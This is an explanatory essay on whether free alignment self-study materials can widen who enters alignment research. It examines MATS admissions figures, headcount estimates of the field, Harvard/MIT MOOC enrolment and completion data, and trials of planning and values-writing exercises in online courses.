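# Can open self-study materials widen who contributes to alignment research?

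## What widening the field would mean and how to measure it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Researchers study, among other things, what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer (interpretability), whether a model will deceive its users, and how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer easily check. Alignment is one part of AI safety, a looser term that also covers misuse, security and policy. Few sources count alignment researchers separately, so most figures on the field cover AI safety as a whole.

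Newcomers can learn much of the subject for free from open self-study materials, which are public reading lists, lectures, exercises and code that anyone can use without applying or having a teacher. *Self-study*, an online directory, lists 24 such resources, which vary widely in length and difficulty. Google DeepMind's short course takes 75 minutes, while the AI Safety Atlas, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is a full textbook. The directory also lists university courses from Harvard and Stanford, a reading list heavy with mathematics by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and coding exercises from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) for people who want technical jobs. Some of these resources are also the syllabus of a taught programme with limited places, so anyone can work through the same exercises as an admitted student, but without the teaching. Massive open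 online courses, or MOOCs, are similar in that anyone may join them for free or cheaply. Universities have run MOOCs for far longer, and much of the better evidence on who finishes free courses comes from them.

The usual argument for bringing more people into the field is that it has too few, but a separate argument concerns who they are. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) found that researchers generally doubted that existing approaches cover the plausible options. More than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, and men and women differed on whether the work requires an engineering background. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Yet at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, only 30 of 3,307 safety and ethics papers focused on race.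 This count cannot show that different authors would have chosen different topics, but it is a reason to investigate whether they would.

### From reader to researcher

To get a paid alignment job through open materials, a person has to find them, start them, finish enough to be useful, produce a first piece of research, and persuade someone to pay for more.

People already connected to the field can find the material most easily. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of their roughly 125 researchers by posting on one forum, LessWrong, which suggests that much of the field's news spreads through it. Starting and finishing the material then takes prior knowledge, usually programming and some mathematics. It also takes many unpaid hours, and a parent with a full-time job has fewer of those than a graduate student.

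Organisers can help people through this stretch by forming a cohort, a group that studies the same material on the same schedule, with a facilitator who leads the discussions but doesn't direct anyone's research. A light-touch intervention, a short automated prompt such as a planning exercise or a reminder, takes fewer resources. Learners can also take on a commitment device, an arrangement that penalises them for not following through, such as a deposit they get back only on completion.

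Research is harder to produce alone, and at this stage most newcomers look for a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides their project. Mentors are scarce. MATS (2026), a fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, of whom about 600 reached the final stage. Time is a barrier again, because MATS asks fellows for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks, though it may make exceptions for people with other commitments. Prior knowledge matters too, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with research. Over three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom had done well on the test, and that narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation. Still, the test may have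 kept out some people who would have done good work.

Contacts also matter. At MATS, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other kind of reference. Such a referee may well know something true about the applicant, but a person who has studied alone in a city with no alignment group will not have one. Money is another barrier, because funded programmes pay people after admission and applicants must fund the months of preparation themselves. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes for people outside the usual hiring routes and finds that most require neither a PhD nor publications. However, their application windows are short, and many for the coming winter had closed by October, so an outsider who is ready to apply can miss the deadline simply because they didn't know it.

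### Number and share

The field can widen in number, meaning more people from under-represented groups contribute than before, or in share, meaning they make up a larger part of all contributors. A programme can achieve one without the other.

Suppose 1,000 people start a curriculum and 100 of them come from an under-represented group. 5% of that group finish it, compared with 10% of the other readers.

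| | Readers | Finish rate | Completers | Share of readers | Share of completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented group | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 5.3% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 10% | 90 | 90% | 94.7% |

The group gains five people who finish the material, assuming none of them would have learned the subject elsewhere. But the group's share of those who finish is just over half its share of those who open the material.

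Whether the field becomes more or less mixed also depends on the group's share of the people already in it. Suppose all 95 completers, 5 of them from the group, join a field of 400. If 12 of the 400 (3%) belonged to the group, its share rises to 17 of 495 (3.4%), despite its lower finish rate. If 40 of the 400 (10%) did, its share falls to 45 of 495 (9.1%). The share rises only when the group makes up more of the newcomers than of the existing field, so course data alone can't show whether the field will become more mixed.

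MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 21 women passed the mentors' bar in the ninth cohort and 30 in the tenth. Their share of everyone who passed and had a recorded gender fell from 31% to 28%, while their share of applicants rose from 29% to 31%. In the tenth cohort, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women passed. Chance could explain a gap that small, and women's share of those who passed would have risen if four more women had passed in place of four men. Gender is missing for well over a third of applicants in both cohorts.

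### Completion rates, counterfactuals and selection

A completion rate is the number of completers divided by the size of some stated group, and the choice of group can change the result severalfold. A registrant signs up for a course, a participant opens it at least once, and a completer earns a passing grade. If a hypothetical course has 10,000 registrants, 5,000 participants and 500 completers, its completion rate is 5% of registrants or 10% of participants. If 1,000 people said at the start that they meant to finish and 300 of them did, the rate for that group is 30%. Admission rates also depend on the group chosen. The 120 offers at MATS are 5.5% of applicants and 20% of those in the final stage. The choice also affects comparisons between countries. If people in one country often sign up out of curiosity, their completion rate will be low among registrants but may be about average among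 those who meant to finish.

None of these rates shows whether a course brought anyone into the field. That requires an estimate of how many participants were counterfactual entrants, people who would not have entered the field without the course or programme. A doctoral student whose supervisor works on interpretability may value ARENA's exercises but would probably have entered the field anyway. A web developer who finds the same exercises by accident and changes career because of them is a counterfactual entrant, but the statistics count each of these people as one completer.

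Selection effects make it easy to confuse a programme's results with its effect. These are differences in results that come from who was admitted or chose to join, not from what the programme did. For example, a fellowship might pick 100 strong applicants, 80 of whom later work in alignment. If 70 would have done so without it, the fellowship added ten people, and its "80% placement rate" mostly reflects how well it chose. In MATS's data, people who apply a second time do better than first-time applicants. Perhaps they studied in between, or perhaps only the stronger and more determined ones came back, in which case the studying may have done nothing. MATS notes that separating these explanations would require tracking each returner's earlier cohort and result. It also warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and attracts the more successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an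 upper bound.

The cleanest way to measure a course's effect is to offer it at random to some of the people who want it and compare them with the rest, since chance then decides who is in which group. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed admission is weaker, but much better than having no comparison group.

### Who does the work now

No census of alignment researchers exists. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory says AI safety research has no authoritative definition, and it had to write its own before it could count papers. Every headcount therefore depends on a decision about whom to include.

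The most detailed count by organisation is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". Commenters thought the figures for the big companies were too low. One noticed that the author kept revising past years upwards and suggested that the technical count might be short by 50 to 100%; the author replied that changes of method could explain some of the revisions. A count by organisation will also miss most people who taught themselves and work independently, which limits its use for the present question.

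Other estimates run higher. BlueDot, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, says that about 2,000 people work on AI safety full-time, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number working on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand people". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted authors at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 who had written on safety but not on ethics. Only 1,233 of them had two or more papers. A programme that produced many people who co-author one safety paper and move on could therefore look like a great success or a modest one, depending on whether they count as contributors.

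ETO finds that 21% of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an American author and 12% had a Chinese one. Germany followed at 5%, and Britain and India at 4% each. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period. In a smaller set of highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and India's falls to 2%, no doubt partly because newer articles have had less time to collect citations. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe. They recruited mainly through one conference, so the near-absence of Asia may reflect conference attendance more than where the research is done.

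The evidence on gender is thinner. Berg and colleagues describe their 2024 sample, most of whom were under 30, as 84% male and also as having nine men for every woman, which is consistent if about 7% gave some other answer or none. Whether that gender balance is unusual for AI depends on the comparison. Women were 10% of the AI researchers surveyed for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), while *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites a figure of 22% for AI and machine learning as a whole. Women made up 31% of recent MATS applicants, a higher share than in any of these sources. Because the figures describe different populations at different dates, the difference is not evidence of progress or of women dropping out later.

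Bo and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed had a PhD or were working on one, and 71% were in academia. Applicants to training programmes have fewer credentials, though this may be changing. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 28% of applicants to the ninth cohort had doctoral-level education, up from 20% in the sixth. Its commentary describes a drift towards fewer credentials, but its table contradicts this at least up to the ninth cohort. There is no good figure for previous occupation, because the surveys record where researchers work now and nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of them what they did before.

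Without a census of the field, there is no reliable baseline. A course can provide some evidence that the number of contributors from a group has grown by reporting that it reached more women, more career-changers or more people in India. It cannot show that the group's share of the field has grown, because women's current share is uncertain by a factor of about two and career-changers' share is unknown. Nor can anyone say with confidence that self-taught entrants differ from other researchers.

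### Hope and doubt

One reason for hope is that a public curriculum can serve another reader at almost no cost, whereas a fellowship with nearly as many mentors as fellows can grow only as fast as it finds mentors. BlueDot wants 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030, and one-to-one supervision seems unlikely to get anywhere near that. The field is also small enough for low success rates to matter. If 10,000 people read a curriculum and 60 of them become technical researchers who would otherwise have done something else, that adds a tenth to a workforce of 600. Formal barriers are already low, since MATS requires no prior experience in AI safety, and free material gives people without the right university or employer some way to prepare.

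Open materials may not widen the field much, because they are also available to people who already have advantages. People with spare time, technical degrees and friends in the field can get more out of the same reading list, and university MOOCs show a similar social gap. Many of those who finish may have been on their way into the field already. The main shortage may also be of places rather than reading material. MATS had about 18 applicants for every offer in summer 2026, so a better-read public might mostly mean more applicants, with mentors, referees and funders still deciding who gets through. On this view, widening the field requires more places and support at later stages, and without them a curriculum will leave people well informed but doing the same work as before.

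## Harvard's and MIT's free online courses: who enrolled and who finished

In May 2012 Harvard and MIT founded edX, a non-profit platform where anyone could take their courses for free. "Year of the MOOC" became a catchphrase, and according to the Harvard Gazette's *Massive study on MOOCs*, some enthusiasts thought residential colleges were becoming obsolete. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente recount in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) that Daphne Koller, co-founder of the rival platform Coursera, planned for the world's best universities to teach people outside higher education online. Technologists had promised much the same of radio in the 1930s and of television in the 1960s.

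Harvard and MIT hoped their free online courses would reach a wider range of people, and publishers of open alignment curricula hope for something similar. The two universities recorded who signed up and how far each person got, and they let researchers use the data.

### Who enrolled in the United States

*Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) studied 68 courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014. About a million people opened at least one of them. edX had no figures on their incomes, so Hansen and Reich matched American participants' mailing addresses to census block groups, neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people with known median income and average education. They matched 164,198 participants aged 13 to 69, or 57% of the American participants in that age range.

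The average participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was $23,181. Hansen and Reich also compared the odds of taking part, meaning the chance that a person takes part divided by the chance that they don't. An extra $20,000 of neighbourhood income was associated with 27% higher odds, and an extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood with 69% higher odds. Among teenagers, three more years of parental education, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with nearly triple the odds.

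Regional differences explain only part of this. Participants' neighbourhoods were about $10,500 richer than those of other people of the same age in the same state, and about $6,750 richer than those of people of the same age in the same county. Participants also tended to live in more densely populated places than other Americans, so the courses did not mainly reach people who lived far from a university. Hansen and Reich used internet connections to check whether people who gave no usable address could have distorted the results. These people seemed to live in slightly richer areas than the rest, at least when all ages were taken together.

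Hansen and Reich compared participants with the whole American population, most of whom would never take a university course in any form. A free course can attract an audience that is well-off but still broader than the student body of the university that made it. Hansen and Reich didn't compare participants with students on campus, so their figures can't show whether MOOCs were more or less exclusive than the teaching they were supposed to open up.

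### Who finished

Among people who had opened a course, background mattered much less. Hansen and Reich compared participants of the same age in the same course and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in neighbourhood education raised the odds of earning a certificate by 7%. The same difference nearly doubled the odds of opening a course. For participants as a whole, most of the social gap among certificate earners therefore already existed among those who opened a course.

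Teenagers were an exception. Among otherwise similar teenagers in the same course, those with at least one parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of finishing of those whose parents had none. If 5% of the second group finished, about 8.4% of the first would. The advantage was smaller for older participants, perhaps because an adult's own education and job come to matter more than their parents'. The estimate for teenagers is also less certain than the others, because only about a third of participants reported their parents' education and the analysis of 13- to 17-year-olds had 2,112 observations.

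The figures for gender follow the adult pattern. Women made up 17% of participants in the average computer science course, 23% in other science and engineering courses and 45% in the humanities, according to *HarvardX and MITx* (Ho, Chuang and colleagues, 2015), the universities' report on the same two years. But the completion rates of women and men in the same course differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Having a bachelor's degree added 0.8 points to a base completion rate of 6.5%, after adjusting for age, gender and country. Being over 30 added 2.5 points.

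Seventeen percent is within the range of estimates for women's share of AI researchers. A curriculum that drew the same audience as a typical computer science MOOC would therefore leave the field about as male as it is now, even if women finished it as often as men.

Unequal use doesn't prove that free courses increased inequality. Hansen and Reich write that free technology may help everyone while either closing or widening the gap between rich and poor. They think their data look more like the gap is widening, but they couldn't observe what participants would have learned without the courses. They also mention *Sesame Street*. Early research found that better-off children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it had still narrowed a gap in school readiness. A poor teenager with no other access to a computer science teacher may gain more from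 one MOOC than a rich one with several alternatives.

### Six years of registrations around the world

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente studied every course that Harvard and MIT had run on edX up to May 2018, a total of 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million learners. In the average run, 52% of registrants never opened the course. Registration often opened months ahead, and people also used it as a bookmark, so not all of these registrants had lost interest in the teaching.

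The share of new learners who registered for another Harvard or MIT course the following year fell from 38% for those who first registered in 2012–13 to 27%, 23% and 12% for the next three yearly groups. The article's text gives 7% for the 2016–17 group, but the counts in its supplementary table (53,030 of 531,213) give 10% and are more reliable. These figures don't include people who moved on to another university's course. edX came to have more than 100 partners, so part of the fall may be due to learners having more courses to choose from.

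Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente grouped countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, knowledge and standard of living. The last two columns below show their certificate counts divided by their registration counts.

| Development level of country | Share of registrations, 2012–13 | Share of registrations, 2017–18 | Share of certificates, 2012–13 | Share of certificates, 2017–18 | Certificates per 100 registrations, 2012–13 | Certificates per 100 registrations, 2017–18 |
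|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59.3% | 55.6% | 62.0% | 68.7% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| High | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 21.4% | 23.4% | 19.2% | 13.9% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 3.6% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the growth came from the most affluent countries, though the article's claim that nearly all of it did is stronger than its own table supports. Very highly developed countries supplied 62% of the growth in yearly registrations up to the peak in 2015–16, and 74% of the growth in certificates up to their peak a year earlier. The poorest countries' share of registrations remained about as small as it was at the start.

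The sharp fall in certificates for poorer countries probably has a lot to do with price. In the early years, edX gave a free certificate to anyone who passed, and in 2013–14 there were about 60,400 certificates and 60,300 completions. By 2017–18 there were 30,650 completions but only 20,876 certificates, close to the 21,321 completions by people who had paid for the certificate track. By then, the certificate columns mostly count students who passed and paid, and leave out students in poor countries who passed without paying.

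When certificates were free, registrants from some poorer countries earned them at higher rates than those from some richer ones. *HarvardX and MITx*, the first-year report by Ho, Reich and colleagues (2014), ranked 77 countries by the percentage of registrants who earned a certificate. Spain came first with 13.7%, and the United States came 55th. Sudan (8.3%) and Uganda (7.6%) ranked above the United Kingdom (7.1%). This looks like a selection effect, since a Ugandan who had heard of edX in its first year and had a connection good enough for video lectures was probably more determined than the average British registrant.

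### The dispute over completion

In 2017–18, 3.1% of people who opened a Harvard or MIT course completed it, down from 5.0% four years earlier. Critics took such figures as proof that massive open online courses (MOOCs) had failed. The universities' researchers replied that a completion rate is a bad measure of a free course.

In July 2013 the president of edX, Anant Agarwal, appeared on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical American news show. Registrations for Harvard's courses rose from 406 on the day of the broadcast to 1,356 the next day. Ho and colleagues compared the five days before the show with the five days after. The number of new registrants per day who would go on to earn a certificate doubled, from 12 to 24, but their completion rate, the usual measure of a course's success, fell from 3.2% to 2.5%.

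In ChinaX, a Harvard history course taught in short modules, the completion rate more than tripled between the first and third modules, but the number of people finishing fell from about 3,000 to about 1,600. The first module had 29,706 participants, of whom 10% earned a certificate. Participation fell by two-thirds in the second module and then halved in the third, where the completion rate was 32.5%.

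If the goal is more trained people, the defenders are right that the number who finish matters more than the completion rate, which a programme can raise by turning away people who are only curious. But Hansen and Reich compared rich and poor participants in the same course, and a low overall rate has no bearing on that comparison. The defence would explain the gap they found only if poorer teenagers were less interested in finishing to begin with, and the studies offer no evidence that they were.

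Defenders of the courses also argued that many registrants never meant to finish. In a survey across 35 courses, 57% of those who answered said they planned to earn a certificate. Of these, 24% did, compared with 8% of everyone in the surveyed courses. Ho and colleagues treat 57% as an upper limit, because only a third of participants answered and those who did were much keener than the rest. Casual visitors therefore explain much of the low overall rate, but about three in four of the people who said they planned to earn a certificate didn't get one. In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's larger data set, completion among people who intended to finish was lower still, between 11.5% and 17.7%, and showed no lasting improvement after 2014–15 despite work on course development and research. Researchers ran trials of plans, reminders and deadlines for people who intended to finish.

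In courses that offered a certificate with an identity check for between $25 and $250, 59% of the learners who paid for one passed, compared with 5% of those who didn't. Ho and colleagues say they can't tell whether paying made people more committed or whether committed people were more likely to pay. In later years, between 44% and 56% of paying learners passed. The makeup of the paying group strengthens the charge of inequality, because these learners were older than the others, more often American and more often graduates.

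A stronger reply is that the courses reached many people without degrees. In the first year 234,463 registrants, a third of those who reported their education, had completed high school at most. Isaac Chuang of MIT, one of the lead researchers, said in MIT News' *MIT and Harvard release working papers on open online courses* that the courses were reaching communities "very different from typical students on campuses at traditional universities". But the third includes undergraduates halfway through a degree, because the survey asked for the highest level people had completed, and the median registrant in several of MIT's engineering courses was 23 to 25 years old. Graduates were also more common among certificate earners (74%) than among registrants (66%), though the difference was smaller in the average course (70% against 66%).

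Even so, about a quarter of the 43,196 certificates that year, or around 11,000, went to people without a bachelor's degree. No campus course could have reached nearly as many. Some of these people would surely have learned the subject elsewhere, though nobody knows how many, and it's unlikely that all of them would have. The courses therefore widened participation in absolute numbers, which the critics' evidence on shares doesn't refute.

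The last part of the defence is that many learners were teachers, but people often misquote the figure. Chuang told MIT News, in *Study on MOOCs provides new insights on an evolving space*, that "in some cases as many as 39 percent" of learners were teachers. In the report itself, 39% is the overall share who had ever taught, among the 84,355 respondents in 21 courses who answered that question. The share was 28% in MIT's courses and 50% in Harvard's, and it reached 67% in one Harvard course on education. The four-year report on 290 courses, which MIT News summarised, put it at 32%.

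If one teacher passes a course on to a hundred pupils, a count of certificates misses nearly all of its effect. But only 21% of the teachers in the two-year survey taught the subject of the course they were taking, so about 6,100 people could use the content directly in their teaching. Nobody measured how many did, or in which schools. Hansen and Reich cite Reich's earlier finding that affluent American schools were more likely to create free wikis and to use them for collaborative work. Teachers' use of MOOCs could likewise benefit affluent schools more.

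By 2015, defenders of the courses had conceded part of the criticism. MIT News quotes Andrew Ho of Harvard, who co-led the reports, as saying, "Equity cannot be increased just by opening doors". Three years later, edX was putting some free content behind paywalls and moving into paid online master's degrees.

### Later courses

More recent evidence comes from other platforms, usually from studies of a few courses, so it can't show whether Harvard's and MIT's audience has changed since 2018. Technical courses still attract mostly men. *Recommended Guidelines for Effective MOOCs based on a Multiple-Case Study* (2022) reports on seven courses. Women made up between 10% and 16% of students in six of them and 32% in the seventh. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the students had no higher education, and most had full-time jobs.

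The closest comparison to alignment is probably a set of quantum computing courses on the German platform openHPI, because they also taught a young, mathematical subject with few jobs. *Introducing Quantum Information and Computation to a Broader Audience with MOOCs* (2024) reports that the most common participant was a man in his fifties who worked in IT and had a degree. About 42% of those who gave their field worked outside IT. Only a third of the 17,147 registrations included these details, which were voluntary, so the true mix could be somewhat different. Even an excellent student may be unlikely to change career if he is in his fifties and has a secure job.

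Other research has also found a weak link between background and finishing. *The Crowd in MOOCs* (2024) reviews earlier research in which age, education and employment were associated with completion, but also a study of 40 Harvard courses in which demographics were of little use in predicting who would drop out. Both findings can be true, because a trait can be associated with completion and still be a poor predictor of whether any one person will finish.

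The mix of students also varied widely between courses. *Identifying course characteristics associated with sociodemographic variation in enrollments* (2020) covers 159 courses from 20 institutions. Women's share of enrollments ranged from 10% to 75%, and the share of students from developing countries ranged from 5% to 59%. Courses with a higher share of women tended to have a lower share of students from developing countries, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.63. Course subject may explain much of this pattern. Even so, a single curriculum may not attract more people from every underrepresented group.

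The best evidence that free courses can reach poorer countries comes from health. *Global Use, Adaptation, and Sharing of Massive Open Online Courses* (2025) examines four World Health Organization courses on emergencies such as Ebola and COVID-19, with 96,395 enrolments. Where the country was known, almost 60% of enrolments came from low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Completion was 34% in low-income countries and 43% in high-income ones, both many times higher than edX's rate. Health workers had an obvious use for this material, and it came from an organisation they already knew.

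A subject of worldwide interest isn't enough to attract that audience. Another free series, on public health emergencies, drew 2,185 learners from 104 countries in its first year, but 71% were in North America and 5% in low-income countries, according to *The Use of Open-Source Online Course Content for Training* (2023). The series was available only in English at first. Who makes a course also seems to matter. *Massive Open Online Courses for Health Worker Education* (2022), a review, found more learners from poorer countries in courses by multinational teams or teams in upper-middle-income countries than in courses from rich countries. Those teams may simply have chosen topics more relevant to these learners, or advertised where they would see it, but other organisers could do the same.

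### What carries over to alignment

The gap in who enrols probably carries over to alignment materials, and it may well be larger there. Most people have heard of computer science, but they have to learn that alignment exists before they can look for a reading list on it. If most of the gap opens before anyone starts, making a curriculum friendlier will do less to broaden the mix of people than changing who hears of it and from whom.

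The large completion gap among teenagers matters less here, because alignment materials mostly serve adults who already program or study a technical subject. Background could still affect considerably whether these adults finish. According to MIT News, a typical certificate earner spent 29 hours in a course, which fits into a few weeks of evenings. Preparing for alignment research takes far longer, so spare time and savings will matter more.

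Low completion is not much of a problem for alignment. Harvard and MIT wanted to educate the public, so it mattered to them that thousands of people left having learned little. In a field as small as alignment, ten good researchers would justify a curriculum that nearly everyone else abandoned. Organisers should worry more about the falling return rates, because newcomers have several steps to take after an introductory course and some will drop out at each one, as students did over the modules of ChinaX.

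Averages are also a weak guide when the numbers are this small. If four of those ten researchers were a nurse, a web developer and two students from universities with no alignment group, the curriculum would have widened the field noticeably, even if the other readers had the same backgrounds as people already in it. The MOOC studies can't show how often this happens, because they recorded certificates and further registrations but not what people did for a living afterwards.

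Reuse by teachers may matter more in alignment than it did on edX. Hansen suggested in an interview for Shafer's *The Great Education Equalizer?* (2015) that materials others can adapt might be more important than the courses. A computer science MOOC competes with thousands of existing classes, but most cities have no alignment class, so one person who teaches a public curriculum locally can reach people who would never have found it online.

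## Plans, reminders and deadlines: trials in online courses

Researchers at Harvard and Stanford surveyed people who had dropped out of their free courses and found that the main reason was lack of time. Some mentioned work or health, and few disliked the course (Education Week, 2015). As in the surveys of what learners intended, keener people were probably more likely to answer.

Psychologists and economists thought that some learners drop out of online courses because they never work out when they will study, some because they feel the course isn't meant for people like them, and others because they keep putting the work off. If they were right, a few minutes of writing before the first lecture might keep some of these learners from dropping out, at almost no cost to the university.

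### Writing about plans and values

In a plan-making exercise, learners describe when and how they will fit the course into their lives. The Learning Scientists' *When Theory Falls Short* quotes a weekly version from a biotechnology course, which told learners to describe "in detail, your study plan and desired learning objectives for the week". A more structured version takes about eight minutes. Learners write down two possible benefits of the course and two obstacles, then an "if-then" plan for overcoming the obstacles, such as making coffee if they are too tired to study after work.

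In a value-relevance exercise, learners choose values that matter to them and write about how finishing the course would serve those values. A nurse might choose caring for others and write that statistics would help her judge whether a treatment works. The exercise is meant to counter social identity threat, the fear that others will see you as less capable because of the group you belong to. Psychologists have found that this fear can impair working memory and academic performance. In a related exercise, learners see testimonials from earlier students who worried about belonging at first but grew more comfortable with time.

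In early trials, Yeomans and Reich (2017), in *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, asked some students in three Harvard courses an open-ended planning question and found that it raised completion by 29%. This is a relative increase, which would raise a 10% completion rate to 12.9%. Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) describes 29% as the largest gain from planning, achieved among committed learners who were fluent in English. The effect was largest for students enrolled in traditional schools, who are not the people an open course most needs to reach.

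René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen tested the if-then version on 18,000 people from more than 80 countries in two Stanford courses. It made no real difference overall, according to Stanford News' *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017). But in individualist cultures such as the United States, completion rose by 32% in one experiment and 15% in the other, while learners in collectivist cultures such as India and China didn't benefit. The people who gained most lived in individualist countries and faced obstacles that the researchers considered easy to overcome, such as work or family obligations. The exercise didn't help people who had no internet connection or no time. These obstacles may be hard to separate in practice, since a parent with two jobs has both family obligations and a lack of time.

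Kizilcec, Cohen and colleagues (*Science*, 2017) found that learners in less-developed countries were also less likely to finish Stanford's free courses. They then ran randomised trials in a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Learners did the values exercise, the belonging exercise or, as a control, a reading and writing task about study skills. The values exercise raised completion among learners in less-developed countries from 17% to 41%, according to Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds* (2017). This reversed the gap between them and learners in richer countries. In one of the two courses, the exercise slightly lowered completion in richer countries.

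An increase of 24 percentage points from a short piece of writing is reason for some suspicion. Only 16% of the learners in the computer science course, about 366 people, lived in less-developed countries, which leaves roughly 120 for each exercise if they were evenly divided. Estimates from groups this small vary a lot by chance, and the largest ones attract the most attention. Still, the researchers found large effects in both courses, and MIT News' *Small interventions, big effects* says they planned larger replications in dozens of courses. The article also raises the question of whether the exercises would help women in male-dominated fields, which matters more for alignment than the gap between countries does.

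Doubts about planning prompts arose before the large replication was finished. Andor, Fels and colleagues (2018) tested the prompts in further MOOCs and found no overall effect on completion, ruling out an average gain of more than 3%. In one course the prompt raised completion by 19%, so a trial run only there would have produced another positive result.

### The trial in 247 courses

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues tested five exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford between September 2016 and May 2019 (*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, 2020). The 269,169 students came from nearly every country. They answered a survey at the start of their course and were then randomly assigned one exercise or none. Besides planning and values, the exercises included "social accountability", in which students chose someone to check on their progress. The researchers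 expected this one to help most in less individualistic countries, where if-then plans had failed.

The team collected the data in waves and publicly registered its hypotheses and planned analysis before each one. This made it harder to search the results afterwards for a group in which an intervention had worked. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that the team had expected to finish in six to nine months, confirm the earlier findings and "be heroes".

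None of the five exercises significantly raised overall completion. Planning exercises made students more active at first, but the difference faded after a week or two according to Young, or a few weeks according to Kizilcec and colleagues. Kizilcec and colleagues also concluded that the average effect of such exercises can shrink about tenfold when they are used in many different courses instead of a handful.

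The values exercise did better, but only in some courses. Where students from less-developed countries already finished much less often than others, it raised these students' completion by almost 3% in both years of the study. Harvard Gazette doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. Even if it does, the gain was about an eighth of the one in 2017. In some courses without such a gap, the exercise had the opposite effect. Because the result held in both years, it is more credible than a pattern found once in a large data set.

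But an organiser can't easily use it. The exercise can help or do harm depending on whether a course has a gap, and Kizilcec and colleagues found little evidence that the machine-learning methods of the time could predict which courses would have one. When they used the first year's data to choose an exercise for each student in the second year, students did no better than with a random exercise or with none.

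Kizilcec and Reich think the early results were real but depended on context, so researchers should ask what works for whom and in which course. The values exercise supports this view. Chance may instead have made some early effects look much larger than they were, which would explain the tenfold shrinkage equally well. Both explanations may be partly right. Under either one, an exercise that worked elsewhere will probably do little in a new course unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

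Other research on education has found similar results. *Promises and Limitations of Nudging in Education* (2020), a review, reports that many large trials of letters, text messages and online exercises found effects close to zero, with enough data to be fairly sure of it. Studies with more positive results often measure something easier to change than completion. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* cites one in which personalised reminders raised students' clicks on course resources from 415 to 778 in planning courses. The students in the 247 courses also became more active for a while, but this didn't help them finish.

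Researchers have also studied what people write in their plans, but here the evidence is only correlational. Yeomans and Reich found that students whose plans focused on specific times were unlikely to complete the course. *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?*, an analysis of 650 plans from 15 courses, found that learners who named a time of day, such as the morning, were more likely to finish. The two studies may have defined a specific time differently. In any case, people with a regular free morning can both write it down and use it to study, but asking others to name a morning won't free up their time.

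Alignment courses would struggle to test these exercises themselves. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in completion from 10% to 13%, and most alignment programmes couldn't recruit that many. Preparing for alignment research also takes months, so a boost that lasts a fortnight would fade before learners reached the harder work.

### Deadlines and self-set limits

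Economists who study procrastination have a model of why people break plans they sincerely made. Suppose the effort of an evening's study counts as 6, its later benefits count as 10, and a learner gives anything in the future half its value. When she thinks about next Tuesday, both the effort and the benefits are in the future and count as 3 and 5, so she plans to study. When Tuesday comes, the effort counts as 6 but the benefits are still in the future and count as 5, so she puts it off. Deadlines and commitment devices work by adding a penalty for delay, which a plan alone doesn't have.

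Studies of large MOOC data sets have found that courses with fixed schedules keep more of their students than self-paced ones. Much of this correlation could be a selection effect. People with predictable free time may prefer scheduled courses, while those who work irregular shifts may choose self-paced ones because they can't keep to a schedule.

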